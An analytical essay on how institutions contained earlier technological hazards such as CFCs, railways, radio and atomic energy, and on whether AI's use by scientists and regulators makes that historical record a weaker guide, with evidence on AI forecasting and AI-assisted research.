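# How AI changes the institutions that contained earlier technological risks

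## How dangerous technologies were contained, and what AI might change

Containing a dangerous technology means keeping its harm to a level that a society will accept. Governments sometimes ban a technology outright, but more often they allow restricted use under some mix of licences, inspections, safety standards and treaties. They have regulated nuclear reactors, new medicines, pesticides and refrigerant gases this way, with mixed results.

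Societies rely on institutions to contain dangerous technologies. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and norms for an activity, together with the organisations that carry it out. Peer review and drug licensing are examples. The institutions that matter most for containment are those of science, regulation, diplomacy and public debate.

Many people now consider artificial intelligence (AI) a dangerous technology and ask how governments should contain it. It could also change how well a society copes with hazards unrelated to AI, such as an epidemic or a toxic chemical, because scientists, regulators, diplomats and journalists use AI in their work, and so do the people who want to influence or evade them.

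Containing a dangerous technology involves six steps. Someone notices the hazard, and experts assess its size and causes. A government then decides on rules, agrees on them with other countries if the hazard crosses borders, and enforces them. It also wins the cooperation of the public, who have to comply or at least tolerate the burden. In practice the order is looser, and a society may go through some steps several times.

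### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, in spray cans and to blow insulating foam. They hardly react with anything, which made them safe to handle and also meant that they stayed in the air for a very long time. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases end up. Rain does not wash CFCs out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere does not break them. They drift upward until, at 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then reacts with ozone, the three-atom form of oxygen that shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

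Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy ozone molecules over and over. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and that if production continued at the same rate, their concentration would eventually reach 10 to 30 times its level at the time. They also pointed out that because the gases take so long to rise to the stratosphere, any damage would probably keep growing for some time after people first saw it.

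In this case, the risk was assessed before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. That measurement came from Antarctica, where British scientists had recorded ozone since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. They had started well before anyone had reason to suspect CFCs. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, reported that springtime values had fallen considerably. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, put the drop at the Halley Bay station at about 30%.

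This surprised scientists, whose models had led them to expect very little change in ozone for at least another decade. Those models covered only one latitude, 30° north, and Farman and colleagues complained that people often treated the results as global. Molina and Rowland's 1974 calculation covered only reactions between gases, and they admitted that they knew essentially nothing about reactions on particles. Those reactions matter a great deal over Antarctica, where cloud particles in the very cold spring air help chlorine destroy ozone. The experts had the basic chemistry right but badly underestimated the damage in one region, and they discovered the error through decades of routine measurements.

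Governments had begun to regulate CFCs before the Antarctic discovery. The United States banned most CFC spray-can propellants in 1978, after many shoppers had already stopped buying them. An international convention followed in 1985, and a treaty with binding limits, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987. Rowland (1987) recounted this sequence in *This Week's Citation Classic*. Every country has since ratified the protocol, and governments have extended it to more chemicals. The amended text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* has separate articles for several later families of chemicals, including the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs in many uses.

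Global agreements of this kind are usually vulnerable to countries that stay out, keep selling the product and benefit from everyone else's restraint. The drafters addressed this with trade restrictions. The original text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required each party to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The parties were also to list products containing the substances, with import bans to follow. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs, but it had fewer customers as more countries joined.

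The treaty's other inducement was money from the Multilateral Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries that UN agencies and the World Bank help carry out. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports US$5.14 billion in pledges from 1991 to 2025, of which the fund had approved US$4.49 billion for spending. It is hard to tell how much of the treaty's success comes from the trade rules and how much from the fund, because every country joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison.

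Enforcement had its hardest test in the 2010s. Countries report their own CFC production, and for one of the main gases, CFC-11, the reported total had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and equipment still leaked it, but that stock was shrinking, so scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster and faster. Instead the decline slowed by about half after 2012, as Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) showed in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres, which widens when northern emissions grow, increased by half at the same time. After 2012, autumn readings of CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that winds carry from eastern Asia.

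Montzka and colleagues calculated from these readings that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, on a base of about 54,000. It was the first sustained rise in emissions of a major CFC since controls began in the late 1980s. They then considered whether anything other than new production could explain it. Shifts in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for as much as half of the rise, but in their simulations such shifts alone did not widen the gap between the hemispheres. Leakage from old foam would have had to double as a share of the remaining stock over 15 years, which they thought improbable. The remaining explanation was new production that nobody had reported.

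Finding the source took another year. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined frequent readings from one station in South Korea and one in Japan with models of the winds. They traced at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. They could not place the rest because much of the world has no suitable station nearby. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants (University of Bristol, *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*).

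By 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level of about 5,000 tonnes a year, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019. The timing suggests that enforcement worked, but this is an inference, because inspectors found far less CFC-11 production than the atmospheric readings implied. The countries' own reports showed nothing wrong. Scientists caught the violation because they had instruments that did not rely on those reports, and the first paper still appeared about five years after the new emissions began.

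The results are very good by the standards of environmental treaties. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat's summary of the parties' meeting in November 2026. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a projection that, if present policies hold, ozone should return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery is uneven, and the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, attributed this to unusual weather, and scientists there and at NASA said the hole would have been even larger without the cut in chemicals.

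The treaty also has unresolved problems. It exempts substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5% escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that continuing industrial emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Reported and measured emissions of another controlled gas, HFC-23, do not match. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations in regions that lack them. The same shortage of stations kept Rigby and colleagues from tracing all of the CFC-11 increase.

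### What CFCs left alone

Throughout this time, CFCs did not change how the institutions dealing with them worked. The air in a newsroom in 2018 contained a couple of hundred parts per trillion of CFC-11, but this did not affect how a reporter checked a story. Nor did the gas affect how a chemist at Irvine, an observer at Halley Bay or an official in a foreign ministry worked.

CFCs did not change how people did research, drafted rules or made up their minds. The companies that made them had money and could lobby, but so can the makers of any profitable product, and regulators had long experience of that. The fund, the trade rules and the scientific assessment every four years were new institutions, but governments built them deliberately in response to the ozone problem. The latest assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), draws on hundreds of experts.

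State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, and it comes from staff, skills, money, information and legitimacy. China drew on it when its inspectors went looking for illegal CFC-11 plants. General capacity to handle risk is how well a society carries out all six steps for any hazard, known or new. The Antarctic ozone readings are a good example, since the people who started them in the 1950s had no particular threat in mind. State capacity makes up a large part of general capacity, but a government with excellent inspectors may still enforce the wrong rule if its science is poor.

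### The argument about AI

Unlike CFCs, AI changes the work of the people in charge of it. Present systems, above all large language models (AI systems trained on text), can write documents, analyse data, give advice and, when connected to other software, carry out long tasks, usually for far less than a skilled person would charge. Much of the work of containing a technology consists of tasks like these, including assessing evidence, drafting rules, checking a company's figures and arguing a case in public. Regulators, the firms they inspect and anyone who wants to sway the public can all use the same systems.

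Even the ozone institutions have started to change. The Ozone Secretariat lists OzoneGPT on its website, and in November 2026 the parties agreed to use software to translate their meeting documents. These changes are minor, but they affect how the parties work more than any refrigerant did.

The concern about history can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. Societies contained past technological hazards through certain institutions, those of science, regulation, diplomacy and public debate.
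2. The hazards left these institutions mostly intact.
3. AI changes these institutions.

Conclusion: the record of past containment is weaker evidence about the future than it would be if the institutions had stayed the same.

A historical analogy is an inference from how people handled earlier dangerous technologies to how they will handle a present one. The historical record gives a rough estimate of the chance of containing a hazard with the institutions of the past. If AI changes those institutions, planners need to know the chance of containment with the changed ones. The record is a good guide to that chance only to the extent that the changed institutions resemble the old ones, and it doesn't show whether the chance is now higher or lower.

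People can dispute each premise. The problem with the first is the word "contained", and the record of earlier technologies may have been an unreliable guide even before AI. Some hazards did great harm before anyone acted, and others may have stayed within bounds partly by luck. Writers looking for a success to learn from tend to pick the protection of the ozone layer, where substitutes existed and the public had to give up very little.

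The second premise is the most vulnerable to historical evidence. It holds for CFCs, but some earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons, did change the institutions that oversaw them. If that happened often, history already includes cases in which changed institutions had to manage the risks, and it would be a better guide to the age of AI than the argument implies.

Hardly anyone would deny the third premise in its weakest form, since AI plainly changes something about how offices work. People disagree about how much it changes and in which institutions. The argument holds only if the changes are large enough to affect how well people carry out the six steps. A ministry that can no longer judge whether evidence is genuine has changed in this way, while one that only answers letters faster has not. Whether AI brings such changes is a factual question, and the answer may differ between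 institutions.

The conclusion concerns how much anyone can know from the past, and it leaves open whether AI makes things better or worse. For example, about five years passed between the start of the illegal CFC-11 emissions and the first paper on them. That delay would be too pessimistic a forecast for the next violation if AI helped scientists spot such a signal within months, but too optimistic if officials had to sort real measurements from convincing fakes before they could act.

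## Earlier technologies that changed the institutions overseeing them

Several earlier technologies changed the institutions overseeing them, though CFCs did not. These changes happened in three ways. Printing and radio altered what people knew and believed. Railways, leaded petrol and cigarettes made some firms rich enough to sway courts, legislatures or science. Computerised trading made markets move faster than regulators could follow. Atomic energy did all three to some extent.

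### Changing what people know

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that the press transformed scholarship by putting identical copies of a text in many places. Astronomers in different cities could check the same table and send in corrections, so later editions became more accurate, whereas hand copying had added mistakes each time. Printers also spread Martin Luther's attacks on the papacy too widely for anyone to suppress them.

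Adrian Johns disputed part of this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). Early printers pirated and botched many books, and readers came to trust print only after booksellers and learned societies had worked out who could publish what. On this view, people made knowledge reliable, not the press itself, and they were still doing that work in the eighteenth century.

The printing press's effect on religious authority is easier to measure. In *Printing and Protestants*, Jared Rubin (2014) compared European cities, using their distance from Mainz to separate the effect of the press from that of wealth or learning. Cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Wars in which religion played a large part continued until 1648, and the Roman church never recovered its authority over northern Europe. State churches replaced it there, and religious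 toleration came much later.

In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond uses this history to warn about AI. He grants that the English Civil War had many immediate causes but argues that the larger story was technological. Print output was rising rapidly, religious dissenters could find one another and organise against the church, and Parliament was challenging the Crown at the same time.

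The order of events casts doubt on this account of what caused the war. Charles I had governed without Parliament for eleven years and recalled it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots, who had rebelled over a new prayer book. In 1641 Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the court that had enforced censorship, and the number of pamphlets rose sharply. Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but that was the year Parliament brought licensing back. The political crisis brought down the censorship, and the pamphlets then probably made the crisis harder to settle. England had also had printing since 1476, more than 160 years before the war, which is a long delay if printing was the cause. Historians such as Conrad Russell put more weight on the difficulty of ruling three kingdoms with different churches on too small an income. Licensing before publication lapsed for good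 in 1695, and from then on prosecution for libel after publication served much of the same purpose.

Hammond's general mechanism is more persuasive than the English example. Institutions are shaped partly by how hard it is to find information, strike bargains and monitor people. When a technology makes these tasks easier or harder, institutions designed around the old conditions are poorly suited to the new ones. In a later part of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond expects widely available AI to be at least as destabilising as the printing press. The fear is that early AI could upend the institutions people will need when more dangerous systems arrive.

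Radio offers a better test than printing because it spread within a few years and left good records. German stations carried almost no politics until 1929. They then favoured the elected government, but switched to Nazi propaganda once Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Reception in each district depended on transmitters and terrain. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used these differences in reception to compare voting across 958 districts.

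"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of 18.2%. By March 1933 radio was helping them, and without it they would have won an estimated 41.0% instead of 43.9%. That gain came from five weeks of broadcasts in which Hitler, whom earlier governments had kept off the air, spoke 16 times.

A gap of 2.9 points matters because the Nazis and their nationalist allies together won only about 52% of the vote. But radio was one of several tools the Nazis used. During that campaign, the police were also arresting Communist leaders and Nazis were attacking Social Democratic meetings. Historians disagree about how much propaganda mattered, and a comparison between districts cannot settle the question because it misses any effect that was the same everywhere.

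Adena and colleagues recount that the government of Franz von Papen put Germany's regional broadcasters under the Ministry of the Interior in the second half of 1932, so Hitler took over a system that was already centralised. Germans got independent broadcasting back only after losing the war, when the Western occupying powers set up regional public stations at arm's length from government.

In the United States, radio changed how politicians treated voters. *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg, 1999) studied a relief programme that paid out $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935. State governors divided the money among counties. Radio ownership ranged from 63% of households in New Jersey to 5% in Mississippi. Strömberg reasoned that governors gain little by helping people who never learn who helped them, so counties with more radios would get more money.

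Each additional percentage point of households with a radio brought a county 0.62% more relief, after allowing for income, unemployment, education and other differences. Richer counties received less, other things equal, so wealth doesn't explain the result. The published version, *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg, 2004), also reports large and highly significant effects. The same governors, under the same rules, had a reason to serve different people, without anyone capturing or breaking an institution. Many of these people were rural or poorly educated listeners whom newspapers had not reached.

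Radio could also make a government more effective. Pedemonte (2020) found in *Fireside Chats* that consumer spending rose significantly in cities with more exposure to President Franklin Roosevelt's 1935 broadcast about new social policies. Control over what went on air was the main difference between radio's role in helping this government through a depression and its role in helping another destroy a republic.

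### Changing who has money and power

For most of the nineteenth century, Americans took their disputes over accidents and railway charges to court. This worked tolerably well while the two sides were of similar size. By 1888, as Harvard president Charles Eliot pointed out, a fairly modest Boston railway employed three times as many people as the state of Massachusetts. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) describes how firms of this size hired the best lawyers, dragged cases out for years and bribed judges, juries and legislators. The families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and around 40% received nothing.

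Glaeser and Shleifer explain with a simple model why this pushed the country from lawsuits towards regulation. A firm of size *S* can take precautions that cost *SC* and cut the chance of an accident from *P₁* to *P₂*. It can also spend a fixed sum *X* on corrupting or intimidating whoever enforces the law, and it will do so whenever the penalty is larger than *X*. Each legal system needs a different minimum penalty to make precautions worthwhile:

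- Strict liability, where the firm pays for every accident: *SC* / (*P₁* − *P₂*)
- Negligence, where it pays only if it was careless: *SC* / *P₁*
- Regulation, where an inspector catches a careless firm with probability *p*, accident or not: *SC* / *p*

Inspectors can catch carelessness more often than it causes accidents, so *p* is larger than *P₁* and regulation works with the smallest penalty. Suppose, for example, that precautions cost $100,000 and cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, an inspector catches half of all offenders, and corrupting the system costs $3 million. The minimum penalties are then $2 million and $1 million for the two kinds of lawsuit and $200,000 for regulation, and the firm would rather comply than pay $3 million to escape any of them. If the firm grows tenfold, the penalties rise to $20 million, $10 million and $2 million. Bribery is now cheaper than either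 lawsuit penalty, so only regulation still works. At twenty times the original size, the regulatory fine reaches $4 million and regulation fails too.

The model fits the broad direction of events, but it makes regulators look stronger than they were. California adopted a new constitution in 1879 to regulate and tax its dominant railway, later called the Southern Pacific. The company responded by going into politics, and Gendzel's *The People versus the Octopus* recounts how its agents came to control party conventions, court hearings, elections and the regulators' decisions. Other states had similar trouble. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* describes state commissions as ineffective, incompetent and even corrupt.

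In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could regulate commerce between states, and the following year Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal body to regulate an industry. The law that created it required railways to publish their rates, banned secret discounts, and barred the five commissioners from owning railway shares. But the commission could not set rates or suspend them while investigating, and federal courts blocked its attempts to do more, according to the Cato Institute (2015). The Theodore Roosevelt Center says the law was nearly forgotten until Roosevelt became president in 1901. Congress gave the commission power over rates in 1906, more than thirty years after farmers in the West and South first pushed their states to act.

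California took even longer. Reformers won the state in 1910, and the next year voters approved railway regulation along with the initiative, the referendum and the recall, which let citizens pass laws, repeal them and remove officials directly. The reformers reasoned that a company could bribe a legislature but not a majority of voters. They were only partly right, as wealthy interests became skilled at using direct democracy for themselves, Gendzel notes. In 1914 saloon and brothel owners, using some forged signatures, organised the recall of a reforming senator who had voted against their trades.

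Over roughly the same decades that railways corrupted some governments, they made the US federal government more capable. Before railways, officials in Washington could hardly check on a tax collector a thousand miles away, so they appointed people they knew and kept the government small. Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, matched federal personnel records from 1817 to 1905 with the travel time between each county and the capital. To separate the effect of easier monitoring from that of economic growth, they compared counties with similar local railway building and access to markets. They estimate that if travel times had never fallen, the share of counties with a federal presence in 1900 would have been 14.5 percentage points lower. Shorter journeys to Washington also meant fewer offices where colleagues shared a surname, a rough sign of less family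 patronage. Faster travel to other large cities had no such effect, which supports the monitoring explanation.

The makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes funded scientific research. In 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey plant that made tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops engines knocking. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research, most of which industry paid for. For about four decades the field was dominated by Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on the additive's makers and who maintained that the lead in ordinary people's bodies was natural and harmless.

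The challenge to leaded petrol came from outside toxicology, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he reported that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The US government began limiting lead in petrol in 1973. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Cigarette companies founded a research committee in 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. It funded some respectable science, but it also helped the companies present the link as an open question for decades. To measure how much industry money could matter, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had tobacco ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced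 the companies to release internal documents, and a 1998 settlement with the states closed the committee. By then, medical journals had started asking authors to declare who paid them.

The lead and nicotine cases are weaker evidence against the premise than the railways are. Laboratories changed how they worked because of the money involved, not because of anything specific to lead or nicotine, and any profitable product could have had the same effect. The damage was also confined to a few fields of research.

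### Changing the speed of events

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two US market regulators, published their account on 30 September, almost five months later. They traced the start of the fall to a mutual fund company that used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program adjusted its pace to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and then traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Futures prices stopped falling when the exchange's computers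 automatically halted trading for five seconds.

Regulators kept their independence and expertise in the 2010 flash crash. They had rules, staff and legal powers, but no single record of who had placed which order on which exchange, and nobody could have stepped in by hand within the few minutes available. Within weeks they approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares, a safeguard that works at the speed of the market. It took them much longer to improve their understanding of what had happened and their ability to trace trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission ordered a combined record of trades in 2012, and firms began reporting to it in 2020. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash through fake orders, a factor missing from the regulators' original account.

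### Atomic energy

Atomic energy affected more institutions than railways or cigarettes did, and it affected them by all three routes. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information about making nuclear weapons and fissile material from the moment it came into existence, even if a private scientist had thought of it without access to secret information. The most serious offences carried the death penalty. Outside experts could no longer check much of the government's reasoning about the hazard. The law also cut off Britain from this information, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

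The same law created the Atomic Energy Commission, which built weapons. After Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954, the commission also had to both encourage and regulate nuclear power. It was the main employer and funder of the people who understood reactors. In 1971 a federal court found that it had failed to apply environmental law properly, and in hearings soon afterwards some of its specialists questioned its rules for emergency cooling. By then, according to Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI*, people widely saw the dual role as a disqualifying conflict of interest. Congress voted in 1974 to split the agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975. The new agency's independence is now in dispute again, partly because of AI's demand for electricity.

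Nuclear missiles reduced the time available to decide whether to go to war. The US constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but a missile from Russia can arrive in about half an hour, too soon for Congress to debate a response. The president can therefore order a nuclear launch alone. Seven decades later, Congress still has not found a way to restore its role.

Governments chose much of this. They wrote the secrecy rules and the commission's conflicting duties in response to the bomb, much as they built the ozone institutions in response to CFCs. That makes the premise harder to judge, because a technology can change an institution directly or frighten a government into changing it.

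### How much of the premise survives

The claim that past hazards left their overseers mostly intact is not true in general. It is harder to say how often it fails, because this section includes only cases in which an institution changed. A narrower claim is better supported, that most of these technologies seriously damaged one or two institutions over years or decades while others kept working. The table gives rough repair times, but the start and end dates are matters of judgement, and several of the repairs were only partial.

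| Technology | What it disrupted | From disruption to main repair | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing (England) | Control of the press | 1641 to 1695 | 54 |
| Railways (US) | Courts and legislatures | early 1870s to 1906 | about 35 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | Research on lead | 1926 to 1973 | 47 |
| Cigarettes (US) | Research on smoking | 1954 to 1998 | 44 |
| Radio (Germany) | Broadcasting and elections | 1932 to after 1945 | at least 13 |
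| Atomic energy (US) | Reactor safety regulation | 1954 to 1975 | 21 |
| Computerised trading (US) | Market surveillance | 2010 to 2020 | 10 |

Who repaired the institutions matters as much as how long the repairs took. In every case except Germany in 1933, people in a working institution fixed a damaged one. Journalists and voters forced legislatures to act against the railways. Courts made the tobacco companies release their documents, a geochemist corrected the toxicologists, and Congress and the courts dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission. In Germany, the Nazis took over broadcasting, the independent press, the parties and local government within months, leaving nobody inside the country able to undo it.

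AI could therefore be more dangerous than most of these technologies if it weakened several institutions at once and left fewer people able to repair them. Such broad effects are plausible because scientists, regulators, journalists and lobbyists already use the same few families of language models. Printing also affected religion, scholarship, law and government, but over about two centuries. Atomic energy affected science, regulation, diplomacy and the power to make war within some fifteen years, but only a few governments and companies ever handled it. None of these cases is a close precedent for a technology that nearly everyone uses, in nearly every institution, within a few years of its arrival.

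In the Foundation for American Innovation's series, Hammond argues that the central problem is technology changing faster than institutions can follow. The repair times support that worry, because every repair in the table took longer than the four years since ChatGPT brought language models to a mass public in November 2022. But wide use does not necessarily mean damage. The railways helped Washington monitor its own officials even while railway companies were corrupting Sacramento, and AI may help some institutions notice and fix their problems sooner.

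So far this looks like a difference of degree, but institutions can absorb a growing strain for a long time and then fail. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, only the firm's size changes, yet the courts stop working once the firm is large enough, and regulators stop working once it is larger still.

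## Science: finding and assessing hazards

Scientists usually need years to settle whether a hazard is real. Someone notices an odd reading, looks for a cause and writes a paper. Reviewers check the paper, other groups repeat the measurement or test the explanation another way, and a panel of experts tells governments how serious the problem is. The Antarctic ozone readings went through all of these steps, from the 1985 paper that reported them to the assessments that governments still receive every four years.

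AI has made good forecasts easier to produce and helped scientists write more papers, but it has also given reviewers much more to read and made weak work harder to spot.

### Early warning and forecasting

Software was scanning the news for outbreaks long before ChatGPT. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, sent an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan late on 30 December 2019 and rated its seriousness three out of five. About half an hour later ProMED, a mailing list edited by human specialists, sent a fuller warning that an epidemiologist had started drafting hours before. Automation gained very little time because both alerts depended on news that people in Wuhan had already posted online.

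Automated surveillance can also raise false alarms. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from Google searches. In early 2013, its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official one, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). Current language models understand text far better than these earlier systems did, but they too can only detect signals that someone has recorded.

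The evidence on forecasting is stronger and more recent. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which teams of professional forecasters and teams of AI systems ("bots") assign probabilities to future events. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had won easily.

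| Season | Bot team's score against professionals (0 = equal) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The bots also vary widely in quality. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so an agency that chose carelessly could get much worse forecasts than the best bots produce.

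The Metaculus Cup is open to people and machines. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the Cup on 20 August 2026 and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

Claims of parity elsewhere are weaker. Many papers test models on questions whose answers are already public, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that the answers often leak into the test. ForecastBench avoids this by asking only about events that have not happened yet, as Epoch AI explains. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from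 a single round in 2024. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, which had live human opponents.

Assessing a hazard mostly means answering conditional questions, such as how many people will fall ill if a government bans a chemical and how many if it doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Specialists whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought the systems were still worse at such questions than top human forecasters.

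Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. A government is more likely to ban a chemical after a run of poisonings, so a forecast may correctly associate a ban with many poisonings without showing whether the ban works. To isolate the ban's effect, a forecaster has to hold the other causes fixed. AI can easily work through the many combinations of causes, but nobody has yet shown how well that works.

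Forecasts may also be less reliable for new technology. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. Events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

### More papers and narrower topics

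Research that uses AI is growing quickly. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites a count of about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024. Many other scientists use language models only for writing.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured AI's effect on researchers' output in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then used the differences in word frequency between the two versions to detect AI help in later papers. They compared authors before and after their first paper flagged as AI-assisted with similar authors who had none. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% in an archive that covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, 52.9% in one for biology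 and 59.8% in one for social science and law.

Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest gains, between 43.0% and 89.3%, compared with between 23.7% and 46.2% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. AI seems to make writing in a second language easier, which could help a scientist in Hanoi or Jakarta get a local hazard noticed abroad.

These figures may be too high. The method can only date an author's adoption of AI to a month in which the author posted a paper, so authors in a productive spell are more likely to count as new adopters. On the other hand, the data stop in mid-2024, and today's models can do far more of the research itself.

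More papers need not mean a wider search for hazards. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues had a language model place each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and calculated each batch's "knowledge extent":

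KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the batch, so the measure is the distance from c to the farthest paper. The median of this measure was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that fewer of them were building on each other's work.

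The narrowing is small, and it is a difference between AI papers and other papers, so science as a whole becomes narrower only if AI papers replace broader work instead of adding to it. Most of the AI in the sample was older machine learning for analysing data, and the study cannot establish cause. Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in what scientists read. After adopting language models, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly newer and less famous. Both findings can be true, since a scientist can read widely and still choose a topic with plenty of data.

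The choice of topic matters more for hazards. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated where data were abundant, while a topic's funding and earlier popularity made almost no difference. New hazards tend to start with little data. The Halley Bay record came from a region that the ozone models of the time did not cover, and a scientist who chose topics by how much data was available would probably have worked on something else.

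### When polish becomes cheap

Reviewers and editors have long used good writing as a rough sign of careful research. It was never a reliable sign, but writing well took effort, and people who had spent years on a problem could usually describe it precisely. A language model writes equally good prose for a careful study and a careless one.

Kusumegi and colleagues tested this by scoring the complexity of the writing, based on sentence and word length, and checking whether preprints from 2023 onwards had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.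 Some reviewers may have disliked prose that sounded machine-made, so the reversal may overstate how weak the AI-assisted research was.

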